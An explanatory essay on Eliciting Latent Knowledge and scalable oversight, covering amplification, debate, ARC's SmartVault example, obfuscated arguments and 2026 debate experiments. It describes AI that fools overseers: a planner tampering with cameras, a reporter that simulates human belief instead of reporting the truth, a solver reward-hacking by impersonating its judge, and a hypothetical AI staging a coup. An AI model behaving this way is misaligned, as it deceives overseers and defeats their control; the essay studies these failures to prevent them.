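# Eliciting Latent Knowledge in Paul Christiano's alignment agenda and in scalable oversight

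## What was Christiano trying to do, and what problem does ELK name?

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a trained AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because the model uses it, for instance to predict what a camera will show, without putting it into words. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and gave its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano founded to work on the theory of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that try to do what people want.

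Christiano trained in theoretical computer science and then worked at OpenAI, where he helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a person compares two attempts at a task, a model learns to predict which attempt the person will prefer, and the AI is trained to score well on those predictions. This requires a person who can tell which attempt is better. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) lists tasks where nobody can, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. An AI that makes economic policy could be trained on economic growth measured several years later, but it would learn very slowly. Training an AI on something easy to measure, like users' reported satisfaction, risks teaching it to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

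Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI on such tasks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. It remains largely a research subject. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no frontier AI lab has been documented using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

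### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers often divide their problem into outer and inner alignment, terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer alignment means finding a training objective or reward that we would be happy for an AI to maximize. Inner alignment means ensuring that the trained AI actually pursues that objective, rather than only appearing to during training. The inner problem exists because training selects a model by its outputs on the training data, and two models with different goals can produce the same outputs there.

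Christiano did not expect every difficulty to fall neatly on one side of this line. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he described outer alignment as a useful warm-up problem. In practical terms, he took it to be the problem of getting the reward right when no single decision by the AI can do much harm. A good reward function is nearly enough in that case, because the developers can keep retraining the AI on its own mistakes. He gave an example of how the reward could fail. An AI predicts videos of the future, people pick the video they like best, and the AI brings it about. The video shows a nice village, but someone or something has built the village in front of the camera, and things are going terribly outside the frame.

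### Amplification and debate

Christiano's earlier answer to the supervision problem was iterated amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a weak model, X. Suppose H is asked to name the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. H poses subquestions about smaller parts of the document, copies of X answer them, and H combines the subanswers into a final answer. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(X) for this team of H and several copies of X. In the distillation step, X learns to predict the team's final answers without the intermediate steps. The improved X then replaces the old one on the team, and the cycle repeats.

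At the start, X answers at random, so the team does no better than H alone. X first learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's answers to tackle slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. As long as the team answers slightly better than a single X, X always has something better to imitate. If all goes well, the final model approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of H would give.

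The 2018 experiments tested this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplification learned them almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of worked examples from the expert instead of tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a hand-written program rather than a person. The experiments show that the training loop is stable, but they leave open whether people can break up messy real tasks, as the three researchers pointed out.

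Debate pursues the same end by competition. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AIs see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which AI said the most useful true things. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali. The scheme rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

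The argument that debate might answer questions far harder than the judge could answer alone comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. It models the human judge as a fast algorithm H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one AI may offer an argument x, H can settle any question of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "some argument convinces the judge", and these questions make up the larger class NP. If an opponent may reply with y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "some argument survives every reply". When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

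For example, Alice might claim to know how many primes there are below some huge number. She states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If she is lying about the total, she must also be lying about one of the halves, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

Irving and his co-authors offered this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real training does not find optimal play. In their one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents picked the pixels. Later results with language models are mixed. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy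 as a judge from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy went from 85% to 79%. The drop was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Amplification and debate both depend on the hope that arbitrarily complex tasks can be broken into simpler and simpler pieces until a human can handle each one. The nonprofit Ought called this the factored cognition hypothesis. Christiano told AXRP that one can see this dependence by working backwards through the training. If people and their AI assistants were always at least as capable as the next AI they trained, then the hardest task in the whole process must trace back to steps a person could do. Facts learned from data fit this picture less well, and Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suspect that such facts, more than computing power, will make up AI's advantage over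 humans.

### What the overseer has to know

Help from AI assistants is only useful if it lets the overseer figure out everything the AI being overseen knows about how good a proposed action is. Christiano called this informed oversight. Without it, the overseer of an AI that defends a computer system against attackers may see the same traffic as the AI but understand less of it, and so may reward an action that the AI could have recognized as harmful. And when the overseer cannot recognize a good plan, the AI has no incentive to use its understanding to find one, so it competes less well against AIs with cruder goals.

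In informed oversight, the overseer needs the facts available to the model but doesn't need to fully understand how the model works. Christiano illustrated this with linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. The fitted model probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, even though running the regression is much easier than designing a good linear model by hand.

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that predicts well what a person, Alice, will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by listening to Alice. The model may also contain a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, because this helps it predict her words, but nobody can check a statement about her thoughts. Christiano informally defines information as accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that provides checkable information also provides this information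 along the way, and as inaccessible otherwise. As an example of the second condition, a model that learned to forecast the next day might also turn out to forecast the next month.

One could still train the model to talk about Alice's thoughts by rewarding plausible, consistent answers. A model that describes its understanding of Alice's psychology would do well, but so would one that gives whatever answer will most please the trainer. The second model does better when the truth looks slightly wrong to the trainer. Christiano thought that facts that are hard to check, like Alice's thoughts, would matter a great deal in practice. He compared an AI limited to checkable quantities to a company run entirely by A/B tests, which would use up its customers' goodwill and let its code deteriorate because no test measured either. He doubted that amplification or debate could elicit all such facts on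 their own, though he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available.

### The SmartVault

The ELK report of December 2021 gave the problem a form that others could work on. When it came out, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The report's example is a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the actuators, so an AI operates them. One part of this AI, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and executes one whose predicted footage rates well, so nobody has to understand the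 actions themselves.

Suppose one of these sequences ends with the diamond stolen and the camera tampered with so that it still shows a diamond on a pedestal. The predicted footage looks perfect, so the planner has as much reason to choose this sequence as one that really stops the robber. Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras, including some to watch the other cameras, but a sophisticated enough plan might defeat those too. They also disliked the idea of an owner forever installing sensors to guard against their own security system.

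The predictor, however, predicted the footage correctly. It "knows" about the tampering in the sense that, if its internal computation had not reflected the tampering in some way, it would have predicted an empty pedestal. An owner who asked "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and got an honest "no" could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. ARC hoped that honest answers to plain questions like this one might even be enough to define a safe objective for a very powerful AI.

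The obvious way to get answers is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words. It needs labeled training examples, but people would mislabel cases of tampering they cannot detect. So the trainers use only simple situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that the reporter still answers honestly in harder ones.

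To find out how this could fail, the three authors assumed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The two nets can differ. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into the human's, so it finds the diamond among the points and names its location. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the early footage, the actions and the predicted footage, without using what the predictor worked out about the room.

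| Situation | Is the diamond there? | What a human viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber visibly stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy tampering, easy to spot | No | No | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only situations like those in the top two rows occur in training. Write h(x) for the human's label in situation x, t(x) for the truth and r(x) for the reporter's answer. Training adds up a penalty ℓ over all the examples,

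L(r) = Σ ℓ(r(x), h(x)),

where ℓ is zero if the answer matches the label. The human simulator outputs h(x), so its loss is zero on any training set at all. The direct translator outputs t(x) (assuming that the predictor itself is right), and its loss is zero whenever h(x) = t(x) throughout, which is what the trainers aimed for when they kept to easy cases. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model step by step to reduce its loss, gets no signal from these labels to prefer one reporter to the other.

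Something else must then determine whether training produces the direct translator or the human simulator, such as which is simpler to build on top of the predictor. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first that training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already models the scene. They still rejected the strategy because ARC wanted methods that work even in the worst case, and one realistic way to end up with the human simulator was enough to rule it out.

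A single wrong label breaks the tie in favor of the human simulator. Suppose that in one of 10,000 training examples the labeler misses a theft and writes that the diamond is there. A perfect human simulator reproduces the mistake and matches all 10,000 labels. The direct translator reports the theft, matches 9,999 labels and is penalized for its correct answer. One example has little effect on training, and a strong enough preference for simple translation could outweigh it. But human errors tend to cluster where a scene is misleading, and a model of human judgment can learn to predict those errors. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets the issue aside for the time being, on the grounds that there are plausible ways to reduce the error rate in the training set to zero and that the problem looks hard enough without errors. It assumes perfect labels and looks for training data on which the two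 reporters would give different answers.

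## Why did ARC conclude that amplification and debate are not enough?

ARC looked for such training data by playing a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker then describes a scenario in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works inside, how people answer questions, and which bad reporter the training would produce instead of the direct translator. The builder can ask for more detail and try to show that the scenario contradicts itself or that training would produce the direct translator. If the builder can't show either, they must propose a new strategy.

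The breaker's story only has to be possible, not likely. Nobody at ARC expected a real AI to reason purely with a Bayes net, but they thought some AI might do so for part of its thinking, and that a sound strategy should still work in that case. The failure also has to be clear-cut, meaning that the model understands the question but gives an answer it knows is plainly wrong. A thief quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is a good example, but a thief replacing its atoms one by one over many years is not, because people could argue about whether that is a robbery.

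Christiano and colleagues set this standard because they feared that a method which works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find another. They also thought the standard might make the research easier, since they could test many strategies on paper in the time one experiment takes.

ARC also compared every proposal with an "unaligned benchmark", the AI that a developer would build without any attempt to make it honest. The honest version had to perform about as well, run about as fast and need only a little more computation to train. If honesty made an AI much less capable, slower or harder to train, somebody would have a strong incentive to build the unaligned one despite the risk. ARC's objection to amplification and debate depends on these requirements.

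### Three attempts at better training data

The human simulator matches the labels as long as the observers it simulates provide them. So the builder lets a trusted operator work the vault's actuators, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 vulnerabilities that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it.

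The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a far more thorough observer who checks all 100. This reporter still uses only human concepts but reasons with them as well as it can. It fails to detect the operator's tampering only when the predictor does too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no training example distinguishes the two reporters.

The direct translator and the simulator of the thorough observer give different answers once the AI runs the vault. Suppose the AI finds actions that corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no human knows. The conditions look harmless to a person, and checking the 100 known vulnerabilities doesn't reveal the tampering. The direct translator reports it, but the simulator doesn't. No operator could have staged this attack on purpose for the training data, and one who triggered it by accident would have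 been as surprised as the people watching.

If humans lack a fact, the builder can try to use amplification or debate to help them learn it. ARC used "doing science" as a loose name for everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments, and proposed that AI assistants speed it up. ARC accepted that there might be no safe way to train such assistants, but assumed for the sake of argument that debate or amplification would produce assistants that do science and honestly explain what they find, as far as their abilities and resources allow. Christiano had already explored many obstacles to the two methods, and he thought the most severe were those that remain even in this best case.

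With such help, the training data can include the transistor attack. The assistants discover the effect and explain it, and the operator uses it against the camera and labels the theft. A reporter limited to the old human concepts then gets the answer wrong. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described the hope behind this kind of work, which is that any AI answer that people rely on should trace back to something a human fully understood.

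The breaker answers that the assistants may run out of compute before they discover the transistor effect. The predictor learned it through gradient descent, which keeps whatever adjustments improve its forecasts. The assistants have to reach it by steps that people can follow, and there is no particular reason why this should take the same amount of compute. Christiano and colleagues compared a more powerful future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The model that explains could well take much more compute to train. If the assistants do run out, a bad reporter that uses the best understanding people could reach with the available compute matches every label in training and later fails to report the attack.

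This objection describes a case in which the assistants don't lie and nobody fools the judge, so it is narrower than a claim that debate doesn't work. It is also only a claim about what could happen, since ARC had no measurements showing that gradient descent outperforms explainable science in this way. The builder could still win the round by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. ARC accepted this as a valid move but did not see how to make the argument.

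The builder's third attempt uses gradient descent to improve human understanding directly. In imitative generalization, the trainers search for the change to human beliefs that lets humans, with AI help, make the best predictions. Write z for a possible change, such as a set of new claims about transistors. A model learns to imitate how a person who accepted z would predict the later footage v from the earlier footage and actions x. The trainers then look for the z that maximizes

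log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + Σ log P<sub>H</sub>(v | x, z),

where P<sub>H</sub> is the probability that the human assigns and the sum runs over the training videos. The sum rewards accurate predictions, while log P<sub>H</sub>(z) marks down changes that people find improbable. ARC considered this even more speculative than debate, but again granted that it works. Ideally the search finds the transistor effect for about what it cost to train the predictor, and leaves people's ideas of "diamond", "camera" and "robber" as they were. An operator can then stage the attack and label it.

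But the formula has no term for keeping familiar concepts, so the best z may replace the human model of the world with one that has no concept of a diamond or a camera. This is an ontology mismatch, where the AI's model of the world lacks the concepts humans use. A person using the new model could predict exactly what the corrupted camera will show but still not be able to tell whether the diamond is in the vault. If the model kept the word "diamond" but changed its meaning, the labels could be wrong without anyone noticing.

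ARC doubted that the mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's would be as tidy as that between an AI that represents the world as atoms and people who think in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy models. They pointed to large language models, in which researchers recognized some internal structures but could not interpret many others.

ARC did not think the situation was hopeless. Suppose we live in a simulation and aliens gave us its code. Working out the rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but with the running code we might need only a few years to find the parts that correspond to everyday objects. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. ARC wanted a description of how people would recognize that match for any model they might face, but did not have one. Without it, people and their assistants have a model that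 predicts the footage but no reliable way to use it to find out about the diamond.

ARC also tried penalizing features of the reporter. A penalty on complexity should count against the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the direct translator can grow with the predictor while the human simulator stays the same size, so the penalty favors the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. Penalties on computing time and on inconsistent answers also failed in the worst case, though ARC thought they might still work with cleverly chosen data.

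### Why ARC still wanted debate

ARC's plan for outer alignment relies on amplified humans to judge predicted futures. At one step, a person has to decide which of several possible future people to trust with later decisions, and Christiano and colleagues suggested that two AIs could debate the choice. Each debater would ultimately justify its forecasts by asking the underlying model questions, so the debate works only if that model answers honestly.

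ELK may in turn depend on debate. AI critics could help labelers notice their own mistakes, but a sophisticated critic might be able to make people doubt anything. ARC hoped that amplification or debate would protect against this.

The three authors also considered what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. They would train many different reporters and distrust an action if any of them reported tampering. They would also push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve human understanding. They thought these methods, combined with deliberately tricky examples, had a good chance of catching many bad reporters.

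Some people hope that methods like debate will be enough until AI is superintelligent, and that ELK will not be a serious problem before then. In that case, weaker AIs trained with these methods could help solve alignment before stronger ones arrive. ARC replied that research on ELK would still help developers judge how far to trust debate, and when it is unsafe to train an AI on end results alone.

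The disagreement is about whether an AI weak enough for debate to oversee is strong enough to do useful alignment research. ARC's counterexamples don't settle this, because they show only that debate could fail at some level of ability. Uneven abilities are one difficulty for the hopeful view, since an AI may be far ahead of human understanding in one field, as with AlphaFold and proteins, and behind it in others. The hopeful view also needs debate to work in practice, which ARC assumed for its argument.

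### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious obstacle. A dishonest debater can present an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The problem arose in experiments as well as in theory.

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half of the range Alice was lying about, because the theory gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Suppose instead that Bob's computing power is limited, and Alice claims that x is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. Bob can quickly test whether x is prime, so he knows she is wrong. Alice then splits the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor of x. To refute her, Bob must say which interval does, which requires factoring x, and that may take far more computing power than he has. More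 generally, if an argument has q steps at each of d levels and a single mistake, Bob finds the mistake by guessing with probability q<sup>−d</sup>, which is one in a million for ten steps at each of six levels.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error.

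Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the mistake in the same way in the next round, he is off by at most 1 percentage point. Alice therefore gains very little from hiding the mistake, and Bob needs only modestly more computation than she does.

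However, Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is not stable. Stable means that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of flipping, for some fairly small ρ. When two thirds of published studies find that a drug works, a majority vote among them has ρ = 4. When only 50 out of 99 do, a single flawed study can overturn the result. A July 2026 revision fixed an error in the original definition of stability.

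*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either wins by showing that Alice's argument is too delicate, or picks one of her subclaims at random using calculated weights. Say Alice lists two thirds of the papers in a field as supporting her, when fewer than half do. More than a sixth of all the papers must then be false entries on her list, so a random pick from it exposes her with a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Over d rounds, the probability is at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>, where ρ = 4 in this example. With three rounds, that is one chance in 64 per debate, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose her. With 99 papers per round, checking everything would mean going through nearly a million subclaims. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses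 human judgment only by asking for verdicts.

These theorems make debate's success more plausible, but they don't answer ARC's objection. In them, an answer is correct if a full argument that humans could check step by step would support it, and an honest Alice has to be able to answer every subclaim in that argument. In the transistor case, such an argument would take too much work to produce. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) doesn't answer the objection either. It shows that a judge needs to inspect very little of a debate's transcript, but ARC was worried about the resources needed to train AIs that can explain what they know, and saving the judge's time doesn't reduce those.

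### Recent debate experiments

The main experiments of 2026 used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so the experiments could not include anything like the transistor attack. They do show how well debate works with real judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes five experiments with 507 people in all. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns for each side. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. About half of them began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not improve it. Groups of judges who combined their answers by a weighted vote improved more, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual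 judges were still wrong about four times in ten after a debate, so their judgments would be a noisy training signal.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The model solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged the solutions. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic arguing that the solution was wrong. The solver's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

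Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit it won almost every time by writing at length.

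In a side experiment closer to ARC's concern, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. So a model may recognize a mistake and still struggle to explain it to a weaker judge, even in mathematics. The researchers suspected that the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from, so the result does not show that the critic's knowledge was impossible to explain.

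*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of a stronger AI and a weaker judge on programming problems and logic puzzles. For three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the solver's defense. For the other two, it made no clear difference. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

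Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the AI and its overseer, but all four did worse as the AI grew stronger. If that pattern holds, the weaker AIs would have to make progress on alignment before the gap becomes too wide for debate to work.

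## Why would honest answers to narrow questions help solve outer alignment?

An honest answer about the diamond lets the SmartVault's owner reject one bad plan. ARC hoped that similar answers could also do much to solve outer alignment. It had in mind questions about plain facts, not about what is good.

### Narrow elicitation

ARC called its aim narrow elicitation. It covers questions that already mean something to the person asking, and that have one clear answer for anyone who knows the facts. The AI doesn't have to rule on borderline definitions, teach people new concepts or describe events that they have no way to ask about. (Christiano had earlier contrasted "ambitious" value learning, in which an AI learns what a person ultimately wants, with "narrow" value learning, in which it learns the person's preferences about a particular task, but narrow elicitation is about facts rather than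 values.)

People mainly need to know why things look fine. Suppose a camera shows a healthy person at home. The ordinary explanation is that the camera is recording a healthy person at home. But it might be pointed at a screen playing a video, or at an actor trained to look happy. A screen could show almost anything, so it will show ordinary life only if somebody deliberately made it do so. An honest reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to explain how the deception works. It would be enough to say "something beyond your understanding happened".

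Christiano and colleagues tested the definition on an example about a chair. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing physical fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though it doesn't represent the chair as a single lasting object. If somebody has secretly swapped in an identical chair since then, it would be plainly wrong to say that this is the same chair and nothing has happened to it. If somebody has instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, people could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but the statement would still be wrong because something has happened to it.

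Narrow elicitation may miss other kinds of interference. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have influenced a neuron. The reporter may call this random, since people already treat the detailed chemistry of neurons as random. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", people have a definite explanation, that he knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the word, the reporter must not say that Bob answered from what he learned in school.

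ARC had no formal definition of what it means for a model to "know" such things. It looked for clear cases, where some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and this tracking improves the model's performance.

Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them room to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. While things are going well, no one has to settle borderline cases to tell that people are alive and healthy, and if that becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong.

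### The four-step plan

The ELK report explains the plan with a deliberately silly example. Suppose the most efficient way to train an extremely intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one from 1 to 10 for taste. Once this AI, Cakey, is smart enough, it stages a coup and forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. ARC wanted to obtain the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have learned without training an AI that cares only about cake scores. It proposed four steps:

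1. Search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants make cakes as delicious as Cakey's. The search combines amplification with imitative generalization.
2. Solve ELK. The most useful instructions may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", and people need to know what the simulation implies about things they care about, such as whether people are alive.
3. Write a procedure by which the assisted person scores predicted futures. It would favor futures in which people are safe, keep their options open and decide for themselves later what to achieve.
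4. Train a reward model to imitate those scores, and use it to train a new AI, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

The same steps should work for any other goal defined by its consequences. ARC expected many possible problems in each step. After exploring many of the more obvious hard cases, it believed that the ELK step "contains much of the difficulty of the entire plan." This claim is weaker than saying that a solution to ELK would solve outer alignment, and it depends on ARC's belief that the scoring procedure needs only mundane, unambiguous facts about the future.

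Christiano gave a shorter account in a reply to the question *How is ARC planning to use ELK?* ARC hoped to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If people know everything the system knows, this is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the system knows more, ELK improves the feedback by giving people the facts they need to judge the action. Christiano also wanted people to decide when and how AI helps work out their values, rather than being forced into it by competitive pressure to deploy AI.

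### The delegation chain

The scoring procedure still has to turn facts into a goal. Asking the AI how good an action's consequences are would go far beyond narrow elicitation. Judging the distant future may also require ideas that nobody has yet, such as how to tell whether an alien form of life matters morally. ARC's answer was a version of indirect normativity, which defines a goal as what people would conclude after a suitable process, instead of specifying it directly. In ARC's version, a person judges only what happens to them over the next 24 hours or so, and uses that judgment to choose whom to trust with later decisions. They will usually choose a near-future version of themselves, but they could choose someone wiser.

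Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock the door for a person, H<sub>0</sub>. It predicts that H<sub>0</sub> will have eaten by tomorrow if it locks the door, and will have missed a meal if it doesn't. H<sub>0</sub> asks narrow questions about the two future selves, such as whether each has eaten, whether anyone has hurt them, and whether the person on camera is real. H<sub>0</sub> prefers the self who has eaten, and that self becomes H<sub>1</sub>.

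H<sub>1</sub> doesn't exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom H<sub>1</sub> would choose after asking similar questions. Suppose one candidate spent the following day discussing a hard problem with friends and another spent it ill in bed. H<sub>1</sub> picks the first, who becomes H<sub>2</sub>. The process repeats many times until it reaches a delegate, H<sub>limit</sub>, who has learned enough to judge the long-term consequences. The AI then takes the action that it predicts H<sub>limit</sub> would like most.

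This version assumes the AI can predict exactly what each action leads to. In reality, each person would choose among probability distributions over delegates, and the AI would have to answer questions about what someone would say if it took a certain action. Christiano and colleagues weren't sure it was reasonable to ask this of the AI.

They listed four assumptions. First, keeping people safe and fairly happy must be relatively easy, even while their AI pursues complex plans to gain influence on their behalf. Second, people must accept a future in which AI mostly takes care of the basics and waits for them to work out what is good. Third, the AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and will say. Fourth, the people in the chain must be basically reasonable. Christiano had discussed the first two as "strategy stealing", the idea that an AI working for people can gain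 influence using the same strategies as an AI working against them.

Small mistakes could add up over a long chain. ARC replied that people already run this risk, because their choices today shape who will make their choices later. The AI also doesn't have to predict what distant people will value. It can keep people safe, gain resources and wait, much as a power-seeking AI would gain resources for future copies of itself.

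One reader objected that the chain of delegates might lead to people in worlds the AI considers very unlikely, and that the AI would have little reason to predict those people well. Christiano answered that he wanted the delegates to be very similar to the people who would actually exist. But he acknowledged that later delegates might realize something in their past was bad and not want to report it, because the AI would then bring about a different future and they would never exist. He said it wasn't clear how to handle this.

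### Manipulation that nobody notices

Narrow questions can also fail to reveal an attack on the chain of trust between each version of a person and the next. Suppose someone who wants the world full of paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing looks wrong on any single day, so each version of the viewer trusts the next. The AI could answer every narrow question correctly and still pursue a goal that the advertiser chose.

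This kind of manipulation rarely happens by accident because it takes careful planning, and ARC's remedy relies on that. The person could have watched many other advertisements instead and had no strong preference among them. If 999 out of 1,000 of the person's possible future selves would consider a world of paperclips bad, the one who wants it probably shouldn't decide. By comparing these possible selves, people could protect themselves without knowing how the advertisement worked.

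To apply the remedy, the AI has to work out what would have happened if the advertiser, or any other clever opponent, had acted differently. ARC couldn't specify how to ask or answer these counterfactual questions. Christiano and colleagues thought this might well remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK.

The most common outcome isn't always the best one, either. Under most possible mixtures of gases, for example, people might slowly lose their minds, so averaging over atmospheres would favor the conclusions they reached after going mad. ARC proposed making exceptions for conditions close to those that humans are adapted to, but somebody would then have to decide which conditions matter, and answers to narrow questions don't determine that. This is the most serious gap in the claim that narrow answers are enough, because more honest answers about plain facts would not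 close it.

### Do facts require values?

The post *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* argues that an AI can't learn even factual concepts from factual questions alone. People revise their concepts when they meet a sufficiently strange situation, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Suppose a plan would copy everyone's mind into a computer and destroy their bodies. Whether those people are "alive" afterwards may depend partly on what one values about being alive. ARC's training data would contain questions like "Is the diamond on the pedestal?" and, by design, no questions about values, so the AI couldn't learn from it how people would extend a concept like "alive".

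ARC could reply that the assisted person should reject such a plan, since narrow elicitation doesn't need correct answers in ambiguous cases. Christiano gave a similar answer to a critic who doubted that "knowing all the facts" is a single state, because people may reach different judgments depending on how they learn the facts. Christiano wanted the AI to avoid unambiguously bad answers, and thought an answer was probably acceptable if a person could defensibly agree with it after learning the facts in some way. He asked for a concrete case in which people might judge differently but a wrong answer from the AI would be catastrophic.

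The critic responded that people sometimes make catastrophic judgments, and that an AI searching for highly rated plans may push toward cases where human judgment is least reliable. This weakens Christiano's reply, because someone could "defensibly" agree with an answer for bad reasons. Rejecting every unclear plan would be safer, but it works only if the remaining plans can compete with those of a less careful AI, which is again the strategy-stealing assumption.

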